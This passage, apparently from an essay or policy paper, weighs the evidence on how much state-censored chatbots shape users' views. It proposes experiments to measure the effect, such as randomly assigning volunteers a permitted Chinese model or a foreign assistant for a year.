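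Several steps in the case for large gains therefore rest on analogy. Experiments in democracies suggest that people accept a chatbot's arguments, but users who live under censorship may react differently. The idea that small slants add up over years comes from schooling, where children had to learn the material. Nobody has directly tested the claim that a smooth but incomplete answer stops people from looking further. The case for limited gains has similar gaps, since nobody has shown that users recognise a censored chatbot's slant, or that they stop confiding in it once they suspect surveillance.

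Researchers could test the effect of long exposure without a government's help. They could recruit Chinese-speaking volunteers in a free country and randomly assign each a permitted Chinese model or a foreign one as their main assistant for a year. Surveys would then measure the volunteers' opinions, their knowledge of censored events and how often they checked answers elsewhere. The volunteers would still have a free press, so the test would probably understate the effect of a closed market. If a country with a closed market introduced an official chatbot into its schools province by province, researchers could also compare neighbouring year groups there, as Cantoni and colleagues did with the textbook. The government would have to allow an honest survey.
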